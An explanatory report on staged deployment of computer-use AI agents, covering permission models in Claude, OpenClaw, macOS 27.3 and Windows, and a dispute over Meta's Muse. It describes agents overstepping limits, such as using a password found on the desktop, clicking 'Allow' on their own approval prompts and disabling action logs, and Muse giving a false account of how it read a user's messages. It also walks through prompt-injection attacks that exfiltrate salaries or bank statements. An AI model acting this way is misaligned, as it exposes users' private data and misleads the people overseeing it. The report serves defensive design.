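# Staged deployment of computer-use agents: operator approval and reversible steps

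## What computer-use agents do and how they go wrong

A computer-use agent is an AI system that reads a computer's screen and acts through the mouse, the keyboard or code that controls the interface. Anthropic's Claude Cowork, OpenAI's Codex and the open-source OpenClaw can all work this way. People use them to fill in forms, move data between programs and operate software that can only be controlled through its interface. The agent usually has the same permissions as the logged-in user, so a mistake can delete a file or send money.

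Staged deployment means releasing an agent in steps, each with fixed users, a fixed environment and a fixed list of permitted actions. A responsible person approves the installation, the consequential actions and every later expansion of the list. The early steps are small and easy to undo.

### The working loop

Suppose a user asks an agent to copy the amounts from this month's emailed receipts into an expenses spreadsheet. A program on the computer captures the screen and sends the image to the model. The model returns an action, such as a click on the first receipt. OpenAI's developer documentation represents a click as an action type, a mouse button and two coordinates, for example a left click at x = 405, y = 157. The program performs the click, captures the screen again and sends the new image to the model. The new image shows the open receipt, so the model reads the amount and returns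 an action to open the spreadsheet. The cycle repeats until the model stops returning actions.

The model acts on the computer only through a surrounding program, which handles every click and where a developer can add a check. How often the check can intervene depends on the design. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI recommends that the model write short scripts instead of single actions. One script can contain many clicks, with loops and conditions, and the model looks at the screen again only after a group of them.

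Clicks are hard to restrict because they carry so little information. If a developer gives a model a function named send_payment, with a payee and an amount, a simple rule can block the function or cap the amount. The request click(405, 157) contains only screen coordinates, which may hold a menu now and a "Pay now" button a second later. The survey *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) separates the action that a model selects from the permission that the system exercises. In a logged-in bank session, the model may select only a click, but that click can use the session's permission to send money.

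The screen can also change between when an agent takes a screenshot and when it clicks. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a benchmark paper from XLANG Lab at the University of Hong Kong, includes a hotel-booking task in which a promotional pop-up keeps moving. Agents found the close button in the screenshot, but it had moved by the time they clicked.

Developers can regain some control over an agent by letting it click only on known interface elements. OpenAI's sample program for a parcel-pickup page permits a left click only inside the outline of one particular element, and it looks up that outline again immediately before clicking. This requires access to the page's structure, so developers can't write as precise a rule for an agent that has only a screenshot. Click rules also don't restrict an agent that bypasses the interface, for example by editing the underlying file. *OSWorld 2.0* reports that,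 across 216 runs by GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, the agents bypassed the visible interface in about a third of tasks.

### Where the agent runs

Running the browser on the developer's servers is the safest common arrangement for the user's own files, because the agent cannot reach the user's laptop and the developer can discard the browser when the session ends. But any account opened in that browser is still the user's real account, and an email sent from the user's mailbox cannot be taken back. The receipts job works in this arrangement only if the spreadsheet is online too.

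A virtual machine, a complete computer simulated in software, lets the agent use ordinary desktop programs as well. The operator (the person or organisation responsible for the computer) copies in the files the job needs and limits network access. In *Just Do It!?*, Shayegani, Hines and colleagues (2026) asked agents in virtual machines to create a 20,000 GB swap partition, which was impossible. When the graphical interface didn't work, agents turned to low-level disk commands. These sometimes left the virtual machine unable to start, but the damage was confined to that machine, which was disposable.

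That protection is missing on the user's own desktop. Anthropic's help page *Let Claude use your computer in Cowork* warns that there is "no sandbox between Claude and your applications". A sandbox is an isolated environment that limits what an agent can reach. Screenshots capture whatever is visible, including other people's data. Claude asks before it uses each application, but one application can open another. For example, clicking a link in an email can open Chrome even if the user never approved Chrome. Anthropic can keep Claude from seeing the Chrome window but cannot stop the link from opening.

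Working on the user's desktop is appealing because all the files and programs are already there. But Anthropic makes screen control, which is slower and more error-prone, the last resort. Claude first tries a connector, which is a direct link to a service such as Gmail, and then a browser. For the receipts, Claude could fetch the messages through a connector and use the mouse only for a desktop spreadsheet.

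### Four sources of harmful action

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an engineering post about its programming agent, gives four reasons an agent might do something dangerous. The post's incidents come from software development, but each reason has an obvious counterpart on a desktop.

The first kind of failure is overeager help, where the agent understands the goal but goes further than the user would have allowed. In one case from Anthropic's incident log, an agent uploaded an engineer's GitHub login token to an internal computing cluster. Similarly, an agent filing receipts might be logged out of the expenses site, find a password in a note on the desktop and use it. Anthropic considers this behaviour hard to catch because it looks like reasonable problem-solving. *OSWorld 2.0* records a desktop agent that met an unexpected prompt, repeatedly force-quit the LibreOffice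 office suite and ignored its warnings about document recovery.

An agent makes an honest mistake when it misjudges how much its action will affect. For example, it might assume that the expenses spreadsheet is the user's private copy and delete last year's rows to make room, when the whole accounts department works from that file.

Prompt injection is text in a page, file or message that an agent reads and wrongly treats as instructions. For example, a receipt could contain a line in pale grey type telling the agent to forward the user's bank statements to an outside address. This can work because the model receives the user's requests and strangers' text in the same stream of observations, which Chen and colleagues call mixed trust. OpenAI tells developers to treat everything on the screen as untrusted and never as permission. Google trains Gemini 3.5 Flash against such attacks and offers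 businesses an automatic stop when it detects one, according to The Decoder's *Google bakes computer control directly into Gemini 3.5 Flash*. Better models are still vulnerable. In June 2026 Anthropic rated its new Mythos 5 model about as vulnerable to malicious attacks on agents as Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview.

The last source is a misaligned model, one that pursues a goal of its own. Such an agent might file every receipt correctly but also switch off the program that logs its actions. In the same engineering post, from the period of its Claude 4.6 models, Anthropic wrote that it tests every model for this but did not see it in practice.

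Anthropic's defence in all four cases is to block the action. This is sensible for a check placed just before a click, since the check doesn't need to identify why the agent is about to click. Defences that act earlier are more specialised; a filter for planted instructions, for example, does not stop an agent from misreading a folder name.

### How capable and how careful agents are

Agents already do well on short tasks. The Decoder listed scores of 78 to 83% for leading models in June 2026 on the original OSWorld benchmark, where the median task takes a person about two minutes. OSWorld 2.0 has 108 much longer tasks, with a median of about 1.6 hours of human work. In one of them, a harder version of the receipts example, the agent has to follow a reimbursement guide, match receipts with bank charges, find employee details in an old report and react to an email that arrives halfway through.

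Each task has about 27 checkpoints on average, which produce a score s between 0 and 1. *RSIAgent* (2026), a paper that uses the benchmark, writes out the two resulting measures for N tasks:

Partial score = 100 × (s₁ + s₂ + … + s_N) / N

Full completion = 100 × (number of tasks with s = 1) / N

On a task with 27 equally weighted checkpoints, an agent that passes 26 earns 96% of the partial credit and nothing towards full completion. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, charts full completion, whereas OpenAI reported a partial score when it launched GPT-6 Astra. Newer results also appear on the *OSWorld 2.0* leaderboard from Snorkel AI, a research partner of the benchmark, and in a list kept by the vendor Steel.dev.

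| Model | Source and conditions | Full completion | Partial score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | *OSWorld 2.0*, June 2026 | 13.0% | 49.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | *OSWorld 2.0*, June 2026 | 20.6% | 54.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Snorkel AI, higher entry | 44.3% | 77.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Snorkel AI, lower entry | 31.4% | 68.3% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Anthropic's own run on modified tasks, listed by Steel.dev | 41.7% | 77.9% |
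| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI, 82-task offline subset | – | 72.6% |

These rows cannot be ranked cleanly because the benchmark's August release changed tasks and grading, and Snorkel AI lists Opus 5 twice at the same effort setting without explaining the 13-point gap. They also omit OpenAI's newest model, whose launch IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) dates to November 17. Even so, the rate of full completion has clearly risen within months, from about 20% to somewhere between 30% and 45%. The best runs still leave more than half of the long jobs unfinished or wrong.

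The gap between the two measures matters more to an operator than either number. An agent that scores 96% on a reimbursement claim may already have submitted it with the wrong account code. *OSWorld 2.0* found that agents often skipped the final check and spent under 7% of their effort on recovering from errors and repairing them. They guessed when they should have asked, and some submitted a visa form without the required financial evidence. Separate checks for side effects caught an agent publishing a secret access key along with a code repository.

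Shayegani and colleagues tested carefulness directly with BLIND-ACT, a benchmark of 90 tasks, 30 for each of three patterns. In the first, a harmless instruction becomes harmful in context. For example, the agent is told to post the contents of a text file as a comment, but the file contains a death threat. The second leaves something ambiguous, such as which of two scripts tidies a folder and which deletes everything in it. The third contains a contradiction or an impossibility, such as protecting confidential files by giving every user full access to them. A language model judged each run from the agent's reasoning and actions, and agreed with human annotators 93.75% of the time.

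Across nine models, agents set out to pursue the goal regardless of whether it was safe or sensible in an average of 80.8% of tasks, and completed the undesired action in 41.3%. Claude Opus 4 had the lowest rate of intention (63.3%) and DeepSeek-R1 the highest (95.5%). Telling agents to consider safety and context cut the average rate of intention to 65.2%, and telling them to reflect before each action cut it to 61.4%.

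The researchers refined the tasks until they reliably provoked the behaviour, so the 80.8% figure does not estimate how often agents go wrong in ordinary use. All nine models tested also date from 2025 or earlier, with GPT-5 and the Claude 4 series among the newest, and today's models may well be more careful. But the weaker models in the study give a reason for caution. Llama-3.2-11B pursued the bad goal in 88.8% of tasks and completed it in only 17.7%, because it could rarely complete anything. Its incompetence acted as a safeguard, and the OSWorld 2.0 results suggest that this safeguard is weakening as agents become more capable.

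### Who decides what

The developer builds the agent and decides which tasks to release it for. Anthropic, for instance, blocks trading and cryptocurrency applications by default. A company that builds a product on another developer's model takes over part of this role. According to OpenAI's documentation, that company's application is responsible for the session, permissions and cleanup.

The operator has the authority to grant the agent rights on the computer. At home, the operator and the user are normally the same person. At work, the employer is the operator, and an administrator applies its decisions in the settings. The employee who asks for the receipts is a user and can direct the agent only within those settings. iGeeksBlog's *GPT-6 Astra brings faster computer use and searchable context to ChatGPT* reports that OpenAI left Astra off for enterprise customers until an administrator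 enabled it.

The maker of the operating system controls whether and how one program may record the screen or send clicks to another. For example, Anthropic's option to let Claude work in background windows while the user keeps typing requires macOS 15 or later.

No one in this chain can replace the others. A developer cannot know that a particular spreadsheet belongs to the accounts department, and the employee who does know may not have the authority to let an agent change it.

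Staged deployment therefore sets three gates, which are points the agent cannot pass until a stated condition is met. At installation, the operator decides whether to install the agent, in which environment and with which accounts. During execution, the agent may fill in the spreadsheet freely but must wait for explicit approval before it submits the claim. The third gate comes before any expansion of the agent's rights. After some months of correct spreadsheets, the operator might let the agent submit small claims unaided or use a second mailbox. Such a change requires a fresh approval based on the record of those months, because copying figures reliably does not show that the agent can be trusted to send them.

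## Action rights: what exactly is being permitted

At each gate, the operator needs to know exactly what they are approving. "Let the agent use the spreadsheet" does not specify which file the agent may use, whether it may edit that file, or when it has to stop.

An action right is permission for an agent to do a kind of operation, on stated applications and data, for a stated time. It has four parts:

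- Application: the program or website that the agent may use.
- Operation: whether the agent may see, click, type or run things there. Seeing includes taking screenshots, and running means executing a command or script.
- Data in reach: the files, messages and accounts that the agent can read or change through the application.
- Duration: when the right starts and when it ends.

For the receipts job, an operator might let the agent see, click and type in the spreadsheet program, on a copy of this month's expenses file, until six this evening.

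Researchers who design permission systems ask for similar detail. *Agent Operating Systems (AOS)* (2026) calls for revocable grants with explicit scopes, parameter limits and time limits. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Cross-Interface Authorization for AI Computer-Use Agents*, also record the recipient, quantity and purpose of each action. Those extra fields matter most for payments and messages. An operator can state them as limits on the operation, such as "submit claims under €50 to the accounts department".

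An expansion is any change that enlarges at least one of the four parts. Moving the deadline from this evening to the end of the year is an expansion, and so is adding a mail program. Swapping one application for another also counts, because the agent can now do something it could not do before.

Duration is the easiest part of a permission to overlook. Anthropic's *Put Claude to work on your computer* (2026), the launch announcement for desktop control, suggests having Claude check the user's email every morning. An operator who agrees to this lets Claude read messages that nobody has written yet, any of which could contain a prompt injection. The permission may also outlast the operator's reason for granting it. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with persistent memory, warns that an agent can hold a permission long after the consent behind it has lapsed, usually without any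 mechanism detecting this.

### Rights, abilities and instructions

An action right is permission to take an action, which is separate from the ability to take it. Claude may be able to find and click "Pay now", but it has no right to do so if the surrounding program blocks that click.

A right is also different from an instruction, because telling an agent not to open the payroll file does not remove its access to the file. Anthropic trains Claude to avoid trading stocks, entering sensitive data and collecting facial images, but tells users not to treat this training "as a substitute for blocking access to sensitive apps".

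An instruction does not give the agent a new right. If an employee asks the agent to email a claim and the operator has not allowed it to send mail, the agent should stop and ask. Instructions planted through prompt injection cannot by themselves add rights either, but they can make an agent misuse the rights it already has.

Withholding access from an agent is a stronger safeguard than asking it not to use that access. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) applies Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 principle of least privilege to each task separately, giving the agent only the access that the task needs. According to the paper, an agent cannot misuse a credential that the system never supplied, however capable the agent is. This holds only if the agent cannot get the credential another way, such as by finding the password in a note on the desktop.

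### Claude's controls, application by application

Claude's desktop controls resemble phone permissions, where each app must ask before using the camera or contacts. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) recommends this model for agents and notes that fine-grained control is still uncommon.

Anthropic's *Let Claude use your computer from the CLI* describes the controls for the command-line version of Claude Code. The first time Claude needs an application in a session, a prompt shows the application's name, any extra permission such as clipboard access, and the number of other applications that Claude Code will hide while it works. The operator can allow the application for that session or deny it. Approval lasts until the session ends, even if the job finishes earlier.

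Anthropic sets the permitted operations by application category. Claude can only view browsers and trading platforms, can only click in terminals and programming environments, and has full control of everything else. The operator therefore cannot use the approval prompt to let Claude read a mail program without also letting it type there. The prompt also does not list individual files, so approving the spreadsheet program covers every spreadsheet it can open.

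Some applications carry a warning because they can affect much more than their own windows. Terminals and programming environments are marked as equivalent to shell access, the ability to run any command. Finder, the macOS file manager, can read or write any file, and System Settings can change the computer's configuration. Anthropic lets the operator decide whether to allow them.

Cowork blocks trading applications by default, which is stricter than the command-line version's view-only access. The desktop app also lets the operator add applications to a blocklist and automatically denies any request to use them. The command-line version has no blocklist yet.

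An operator's own list is useful because no developer can choose the right defaults for everyone. In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) give the example of a rule that lets an agent send passport details only to recognised airlines. The rule would be too strict for a customer of a specialist travel agency and too loose for someone who never wants to share passport details. When they examined five commercial agents in May and June 2026, they found no way to set such policies for the remote browser in ChatGPT's agent mode.

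Claude prefers connectors to the screen, so the blocklist may not cover every route to a user's data. A user's mail, for example, may be reachable through a Gmail connector, a website and a desktop program. Blocking the desktop program closes only one of these routes, and the others have their own settings. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide* lists three modes for the browser: Claude asks before each action, an automated review checks each action, or Claude acts without either check.

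### OpenClaw's time limit, and its removal

In the version that OpenClaw documented in July 2026, desktop control was off by default, and an administrator had to turn it on for a fixed period. The command `/phone arm computer 30m` gave the agent control of the pointer and keyboard for 30 minutes. During that time, the agent did not ask for approval before each action. Administrators could also grant permanent control.

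The time limit has since been removed. OpenClaw's *Computer use*, as of November 2026, states that there is "no lease, expiry, or arm/disarm command". On a Mac, the control is now on by default. Once the operator has paired the computer and the macOS permissions are granted, the agent can use the desktop until someone turns the control off.

| System | Application | Operation | Data in reach | Duration |
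|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, command line | Each one approved | View, click or full control, by category | Whatever the approved applications can open | One session |
| OpenClaw, July 2026 | Whole desktop | See, click and type | Whatever the desktop can open | A set period, or permanent |
| OpenClaw, November 2026 | Whole desktop | See, click and type, plus more on some drivers | Whatever the desktop can open | Until someone turns it off |

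Removing a 30-minute limit is a large expansion of permission, even for an operator who uses the same applications as before. OpenClaw's *Node command policy* requires a new approval when a paired computer declares new commands or permissions, and only the old ones work until then. This rule would not require approval for a longer duration, because that adds no new command.

A time limit is most useful for permissions that people forget they granted, but it doesn't prevent mistakes made before the permission expires. It also interrupts long jobs, so a permanent grant may be reasonable on a spare computer with no private accounts.

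According to its documentation, OpenClaw does not restrict the agent to named applications because its agents find the windows they need as they work. One of its drivers can limit the agent to particular windows, but only if the operator lists them before the driver starts, so OpenClaw runs the driver without this restriction. Claude avoids the problem by asking for permission during the task, but this interrupts the work.

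### Listed and effective rights

An agent's listed rights are the permissions shown in the settings or the approval prompt. Its effective rights are everything it can do by using those permissions, which is often much more than what is listed.

An agent with permission to use one application may be able to reach others, because applications can start each other. A link in an email can open Chrome, and Finder can open almost anything on the computer. A logged-in browser extends the agent's access further because it carries every account the user has signed in to. An agent with permission to look up a train time in that browser may also be able to open the user's webmail and the employer's payroll site without a password. If the agent's task is to file expenses, giving it a separate browser profile signed in only to the expenses site brings what it can do closer to what it has permission to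 do.

An agent can also reach the same result in several ways. OpenClaw requires an explicit opt-in before an agent may use the commands that add a calendar entry or a reminder. Desktop control needs no such opt-in, but it lets an agent open the calendar program and type the entry.

Zhu and Wang propose to list every route to an effect, check the action at the point where the effect happens, and make each approval valid for only one route. Their test profile has 12 kinds of effect and five interfaces, which gives 60 routes. They ran 1,732 scenarios on each of two implementations, and an independent checker accepted every recorded run. This is good evidence that the method works when the list of routes is complete. Zhu and Wang make no claim about routes missing from the list, and nobody has listed every route on an ordinary desktop.

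An agent that can click anywhere may be able to expand its own rights by clicking "Allow" on its own requests. OpenClaw hides its Mac approval panels from its default driver and blocks that driver's input while an approval is pending, but these protections do not cover its other driver or browser automation. Rights can also pass from one agent to another. Krebs on Security (2026) quotes an account in which Cline, a compromised coding assistant, passed its authority to a separate agent the developer had never approved.

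The agent can do no more than the logged-in user is permitted to do. An operator can restrict it further by giving it its own account on the computer, with fewer permissions.

### A mail program and a browser

Suppose an operator grants an agent two rights for a morning. The agent may open and read messages in the mail program but cannot send any. It may also use a new browser profile, not signed in to any account, to search the web and fill in forms.

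With only the mail program, the agent can read the user's payslip but has no way to pass it to a stranger. With only the browser, it can send text to any website but has nothing private to send. With both, the following can happen:

1. The agent opens an email that appears to come from a supplier. The email tells it to confirm the user's salary on the supplier's website.
2. The agent wrongly treats this as part of its job and opens the payslip. The salary is now in the model's context, the text and images that it is working from.
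3. The agent opens the website and types the salary into a form.
4. It clicks "Submit", and the salary leaves the computer.

Each click falls within one of the two rights. Refusing clipboard access would not help, because the agent can read the salary in one screenshot and type it elsewhere. A view-only browser might not help either. An agent that can type in a notes program could write a web address containing the salary and click it, and the browser would send the salary as part of the address.

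Zhu and Wang treat this combination as a separate effect. Their system labels the result of a confidential read, and if the agent later sends that result to an outside recipient, the system checks the sending as a disclosure. This is harder with an agent that works from the screen, because a number loses its label when the model reads it from an image and retypes it. It is safer to assume that anything the agent has read in a session could appear in anything it later sends.

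The operator can therefore have the agent read mail in one session and browse in another. Information can still leak between the two if the agent keeps a memory across sessions. Claude's cloud version of Cowork shares its memory with ordinary chats. Anthropic excludes financial account numbers from that memory, but salaries are not among its published exclusions.

The example also suggests that, before approving another application, the operator should ask what the agent could do by combining it with the applications it already has. If an agent already has nine applications, a tenth creates nine new pairs, and in any of them one application could expose private data that the other can send out.

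### Four hard cases

A terminal is a single entry in a list of applications, but an agent that can type in it can run any program and change any file that the user's account and any sandbox around the terminal allow. Anthropic's click-only level removes typing, but it also applies to programming environments such as VS Code, where clicking a button can run code. Claude Code can also run commands through its own separate tool. An operator should therefore record terminal access as the right to run programs with all of the account's permissions.

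An agent that can only view a password manager can still do harm. One screenshot of a visible password can give access to the account, and that access outlasts the session, ending only when someone changes the password. It is safer to deny the agent access to the password manager and have the user sign in to the one site the job needs. OpenClaw's *v2026.8.1* release notes describe another option, in which protected credentials reach supported destinations without appearing in text the model can see, so the agent can use the account but cannot reveal the password.

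The contents of a shared folder can change while the agent's settings stay the same. For example, a colleague may add payroll files to a folder that held only receipts. Taken literally, the definition makes every new file an expansion, so the operator would have to approve each one. A workable grant instead states a boundary, such as "receipts for this month's claim", and an expansion occurs when the agent gains access to anything outside it. The simplest way to enforce the boundary is to copy the receipts into a separate folder. This also protects colleagues, who may never have agreed to let an agent edit or delete their files.

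A model upgrade is the hardest case because all four parts can stay the same, so under the definition nothing has expanded. But an agent that used to get stuck halfway through a visa application may now be able to submit it, so the same permissions carry different risks. The new model may also be more careful, but operators can't tell this from the permission list.

The model fits better as the holder of the right than as a fifth part of the definition. A grant would then name the agent and its model version, and each new version would need a decision on whether the grant carries over. Developers update their models often, so a full review each time would be a burden. A short test on the tasks already permitted may be enough for a minor update, while the evidence needed for a larger change belongs in the milestones between stages.

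Updates to the surrounding software need the same attention. According to an OpenClaw upgrade note, settings left blank on a shared installation now let some agents read and search other agents' conversations, including those of other users. This expands the data those agents can reach, but an operator who compared only the settings files from before and after the upgrade would find no difference.

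## Approval to install and switch on an agent

Someone who sets up an agent for the receipts job may click through a series of screens in a few minutes and remember them as a single yes. The screens cover four separate acts:

- Installing the program puts it on the computer.
- Granting operating-system permissions lets the program read protected files, record the screen or control other applications.
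- Enabling computer use turns on the feature, usually in the agent's own settings, that lets the model click and type.
- Starting a task gives the agent a job.

Setup often combines installing an agent with granting it rights. *AI agents take over PCs built for humans, forcing operating system rethink* (Shivam, 2026) describes three profiles in OpenClaw's Windows setup. Read-only lets the agent see the screen, Standard also lets it run commands and edit files, and Full access adds the camera, location and browser control. Users can adjust each capability, but someone who accepts a profile unchanged may grant many rights while thinking they are only installing a program.

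The acts are easier to tell apart in ChatGPT's link to Apple's Messages program, which Gurman described in *ChatGPT can now control iMessage, raising potential Apple privacy concerns* (August 2026). ChatGPT first shows a screen explaining that it will access the message history stored on the Mac. The user then opens System Settings, turns on Full Disk Access, and lets ChatGPT see contact names and use automation tools. The user can ask for a summary of a conversation only after completing these steps.

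Full Disk Access is the broadest of these permissions. Apple defines it as access to all of a user's files, including data from Mail, Messages and Safari, Time Machine backups, and certain administrative settings for all users of the Mac. A program cannot grant itself this permission through its own code.

OpenAI told Fortune (2026) that ChatGPT reads messages only when a request requires it. macOS does not enforce OpenAI's rule, because Full Disk Access stays on between tasks. A user who expects ChatGPT to look only when asked is therefore trusting OpenAI, even though the user granted the permission through macOS.

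### Who can give each approval

| Act | Personal computer | Managed computer |
|---|---|---|
| Install the program | The owner | The organisation, which may let employees install some programs themselves |
| Grant operating-system permissions | The owner, in the system settings | The organisation, with the employee's confirmation for some permissions |
| Enable computer use | The owner, in the agent's settings | An administrator, who may leave the final switch to the employee |
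| Start a task | Whoever is using the agent | The employee, within the organisation's settings |

The owner of a personal Mac can click "Open Anyway" in the security settings to install even a program that Apple has not checked. Apple's *Open an app by overriding security settings* describes overriding the settings as the most common way that Macs get infected with malware. Apple's check helps protect against malicious programs, but it does not show how a non-malicious agent will behave once it can read the owner's mail.

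On a managed Mac running macOS 27, an organisation can choose default permissions for each program, which the employee is then asked to approve in a single prompt. The prompt shows the names of the organisation and the program, and the organisation's reason for the request. "Allow" applies all the defaults, and "Not Now" brings up a separate prompt for each permission.

One of those permissions is Accessibility, which lets a program operate other programs. Administrators could previously grant it through a management profile, but macOS 27.0 removes this ability. An Apple engineer confirmed the change in *PPPC Accessibility Profile Not Applied on Golden Gate Beta*, a thread on Apple's developer forum, and pointed administrators to the newer system of defaults. Device management can still specify which programs get Full Disk Access. An employer may therefore be able to let an agent read every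 file on a work computer without asking the employee, but still need the employee's approval before the agent can press a button in another program.

The employee also learns from that click that an agent is coming, which matters to anyone with private messages or medical letters on a work machine.

### What macOS 27.3 changes

Apple created Full Disk Access mainly for backup programs, which need to read everything. On 2 October 2026, Apple announced that granting it would require "very explicit user action", according to TechRadar's *Apple will start limiting Mac disk access for developers*. The new controls appeared in the second beta of macOS 27.3 in mid-November.

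The final version of iOS 27.3 had not shipped by the start of December, so details could still change. Appleosophy's *Apple rolls out the third developer beta of iOS 27.3, and more* (2026) dates the third developer beta to 30 November, and TuttoTech's *Sono disponibili le Beta 3 “per lo sviluppo” di iOS 27.3* (2026) reported that the stable release was expected by mid-December.

The largest change is to a setting called Device Control and Data Access. IBTimes Australia's *Apple Tightens Mac Security in macOS 27.3 to Rein In AI Agents* lists what it covers in macOS 27.2: reading and sending email, editing contacts and photos, monitoring the keyboard, tracking websites, recording the screen and controlling other programs. An owner who wants an agent to click in a spreadsheet has to allow everything else on that list too. In macOS 27.3, Apple splits the setting in two. Accessibility is for assistive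 technology, such as software that helps a disabled person operate the Mac. System & App Protection Override is for programs that automate other programs, as computer-use agents do.

Under the override setting, the owner can choose which applications the agent may reach, for example Mail but not Messages. Apple also encourages owners to grant access to particular folders instead of the whole disk. For the receipts job, the owner could select the spreadsheet program and one folder of receipts. These choices narrow two of the four parts of an action right, the application and the data. They do less to limit the operation, because an agent allowed into Mail may be able to send email as well as read it.

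The owner can limit how long access lasts by requiring the agent to ask each time it needs it. This works well for an agent that needs the owner's mail once a month. If an agent needs it forty times a day, the prompts would slow the work, and the owner could get into the habit of approving them without reading them.

A new indicator in the menu bar shows when one program is controlling another through the override. According to Help Net Security's *Apple splits Mac app permissions fearing overreaching AI agents*, early testers complained on Reddit that they could not dismiss it, even for window managers they had already approved. This also suggests a safety problem, because an owner is less likely to notice when an agent starts work if a harmless window manager keeps the indicator on all day.

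Mac owners who still want to grant Full Disk Access now see a much blunter warning. Engadget's *Apple adds new disk controls to prevent AI agents from running amok* quotes it as stating that "Your Mac will not be able to protect your data" from the chosen program. The owner must review a list of what the program could do, including deleting and exporting data, viewing hidden photos and browsing as the user.

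Permissions that owners granted before the update stay in force, so an agent approved in September, on the older and vaguer screen, keeps all its access. Resetting every permission would interrupt backups and could leave a disabled user unable to operate the computer. But developers of backup and accessibility programs can already request an exemption from Apple that preserves the old behaviour for new installations. Apple could have kept those programs' permissions and asked owners to confirm the others. An owner who updates should open both lists and remove any agent that no longer needs access.

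Apple has also made the new screens harder for owners to avoid. *macOS 27.3*, an article on the German site ifun.de, reported that Terminal commands could turn off the warnings and some of the new controls in the second beta. TecnoAndroid's *macOS 27.3 beta 3 pubblica* reports that the third beta removed some of the options for disabling the new protections. This change is sensible because an agent with terminal access might otherwise have been able to run such commands itself.

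The third beta also makes it easier to add a program. When the owner presses the "+" button, macOS now lists programs that recently requested access. IBTimes UK's *Apple's MacOS 27.3 May Tighten AI Access* explains that before the redesign, a program could get onto the Full Disk Access list by trying to read a protected file. macOS blocked the attempt and listed the program with its switch off, and the developer could then direct the user to the switch. Making the program easy to find does little harm if the owner still has to read what the permission allows.

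Turning on ChatGPT's computer use takes 14 steps in the macOS 27.3 beta, up from four, according to a Bloomberg count reported by The Tech Portal. The extra effort will probably stop some people from granting access absent-mindedly, but others may follow the developer's setup guide without reading the screens. It would be more useful to know how many owners limit access to a few folders and applications, and whether they can later name them, than to know the number of steps.

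### A separate account on Windows 11

Apple's controls limit a program that runs in the user's own account, whereas Microsoft gives the agent its own account. Microsoft's *Experimental Agentic Features* (2025) describes a setting that is off by default and that only an administrator of the computer can turn on. Turning it on lets Windows create agent accounts and an agent workspace, a separate Windows session with its own desktop where the agent can work while the user does something else. Microsoft's computer-use agent, Copilot Actions, runs in this workspace.

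A separate account also makes it easier to investigate when something goes wrong. Microsoft's *Securing AI agents on Windows* (2025) points out that a separate account distinguishes the agent's actions from the user's. If both used the same account, it would be harder to establish whether the agent or the user had deleted a file.

The administrator's switch applies to everyone who uses the computer, so on a family PC one parent can enable the feature for the other parent and the children. Windows still asks for separate consent before an agent can access their files in the six known folders: Documents, Downloads, Desktop, Music, Pictures and Videos. For each agent, the user can choose to always allow access, be asked every time, or never allow it.

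Microsoft added this consent step to its published explanation only after criticism. Its earlier documentation implied that turning on the main setting would automatically give agents access to the six folders. Microsoft updated the page on 5 December 2025, after Windows Latest asked about this.

Users cannot grant access to the six folders individually. To let an agent read receipts in Documents, they must also give it access to Downloads, where old payslips and bank statements often collect. Under Microsoft's own principles, agent permissions should be "granular, specific and time bound". Granting access to all six folders together is not granular, and "allow always" has no time limit.

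The user could partly avoid this by copying the receipts to a folder that is open to all authenticated users of the computer, such as a public folder, which agent accounts can read. The user could then refuse access to the six folders, but everyone else with an account on the computer could read the receipts too. An administrator can also keep an application away from agents by installing it only for particular users, since agents can by default use any application installed for everyone.

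These controls were still unfinished in late 2026. Microsoft describes the setting as a preview on its support page and promises more granular controls before general release. The page's most recent dated revision is from December 2025, but in October 2026 Shivam also described the agent accounts and workspaces as under development. Most Windows users can't count on them yet. The workspace also confines only the agents that run inside it, so a user who installs another agent may have to rely on that developer's settings.

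### Muse and the private messages

A dispute arose in September 2026 over Muse, an AI agent that Meta had announced that month. The issue was how much a switch in the "on" position proves about a user's approval. Jason Aten, a columnist for Inc., was trying Muse on an iPhone and on a Mac mini that he keeps for testing agents.

Tom's Hardware's *Meta's Muse AI agent accused of accessing sensitive user data* gives Aten's account. He had been discussing the new iPhone with a podcast co-host in Messages, and Muse suggested that the conversation would make a good article. Aten said he had not given Muse Full Disk Access. When he asked how it knew about the conversation, Muse answered that the Mac program read incoming notifications and that it had no access to his chat history. He then found that Muse was copying a local Messages database and had reached row 187,462.

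Meta rejected the accusation. According to NDTV Profit's *Meta Pushes Back On Muse Privacy Claims, Says Message Access Requires Permissions*, Meta spokesman Andy Stone said that Muse can read messages only if the user has turned on both Full Disk Access and a separate Messages connector. David Singleton, another Meta executive, added that even a bug in Muse could not bypass these protections and that Muse's explanation about notifications was wrong.

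In *Muse privacy and trust*, the independent developer Manton Reece (2026) describes checking part of Meta's claim. He added test code to his own Mac program, which, like Muse, runs outside a sandbox. macOS blocked it from reading the Messages database without Full Disk Access. When he then tried to reach the database by controlling Terminal, which might already have that permission, macOS displayed a prompt that Aten would have noticed.

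Reece's test makes it likely that Full Disk Access was on. The row number is consistent with this, because a program that only received new notifications would not be working through a long message history. This evidence supports Aten's claim that Muse was reading his messages, and Meta's claim that Muse gave a false explanation of how it did so. But Reece tried only two routes on one computer, and he acknowledged that reconstructing what happened on Aten's computer is very hard.

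Whether Aten gave informed approval depends on which switches were on and what he understood when he set them. If Full Disk Access was off, he had approved nothing, and the protection in macOS had failed. If it was on but the Messages connector was off, he had made it possible for Muse to read his messages but had not agreed to it, and the only remaining barrier would have been Meta's own program. Reece's test does not show how reliable that barrier is, and Singleton's assurance about bugs is harder to accept for a switch inside Muse than for one that macOS enforces.

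If both switches were on, as Meta's account implies, Meta has a much better case. A switch labelled "Messages" names the data, whereas a user who grants "Full Disk Access" has to work out that messages are files on the disk. Even so, someone might turn on the connector to have Muse find an old address and not expect it to search years of conversations for article ideas. An operator's approval is informed only if they know roughly what the agent will read, what it will do with the material and how long this will continue. Aten's surprise suggests that he did not know, though he may have been told during setup and forgotten.

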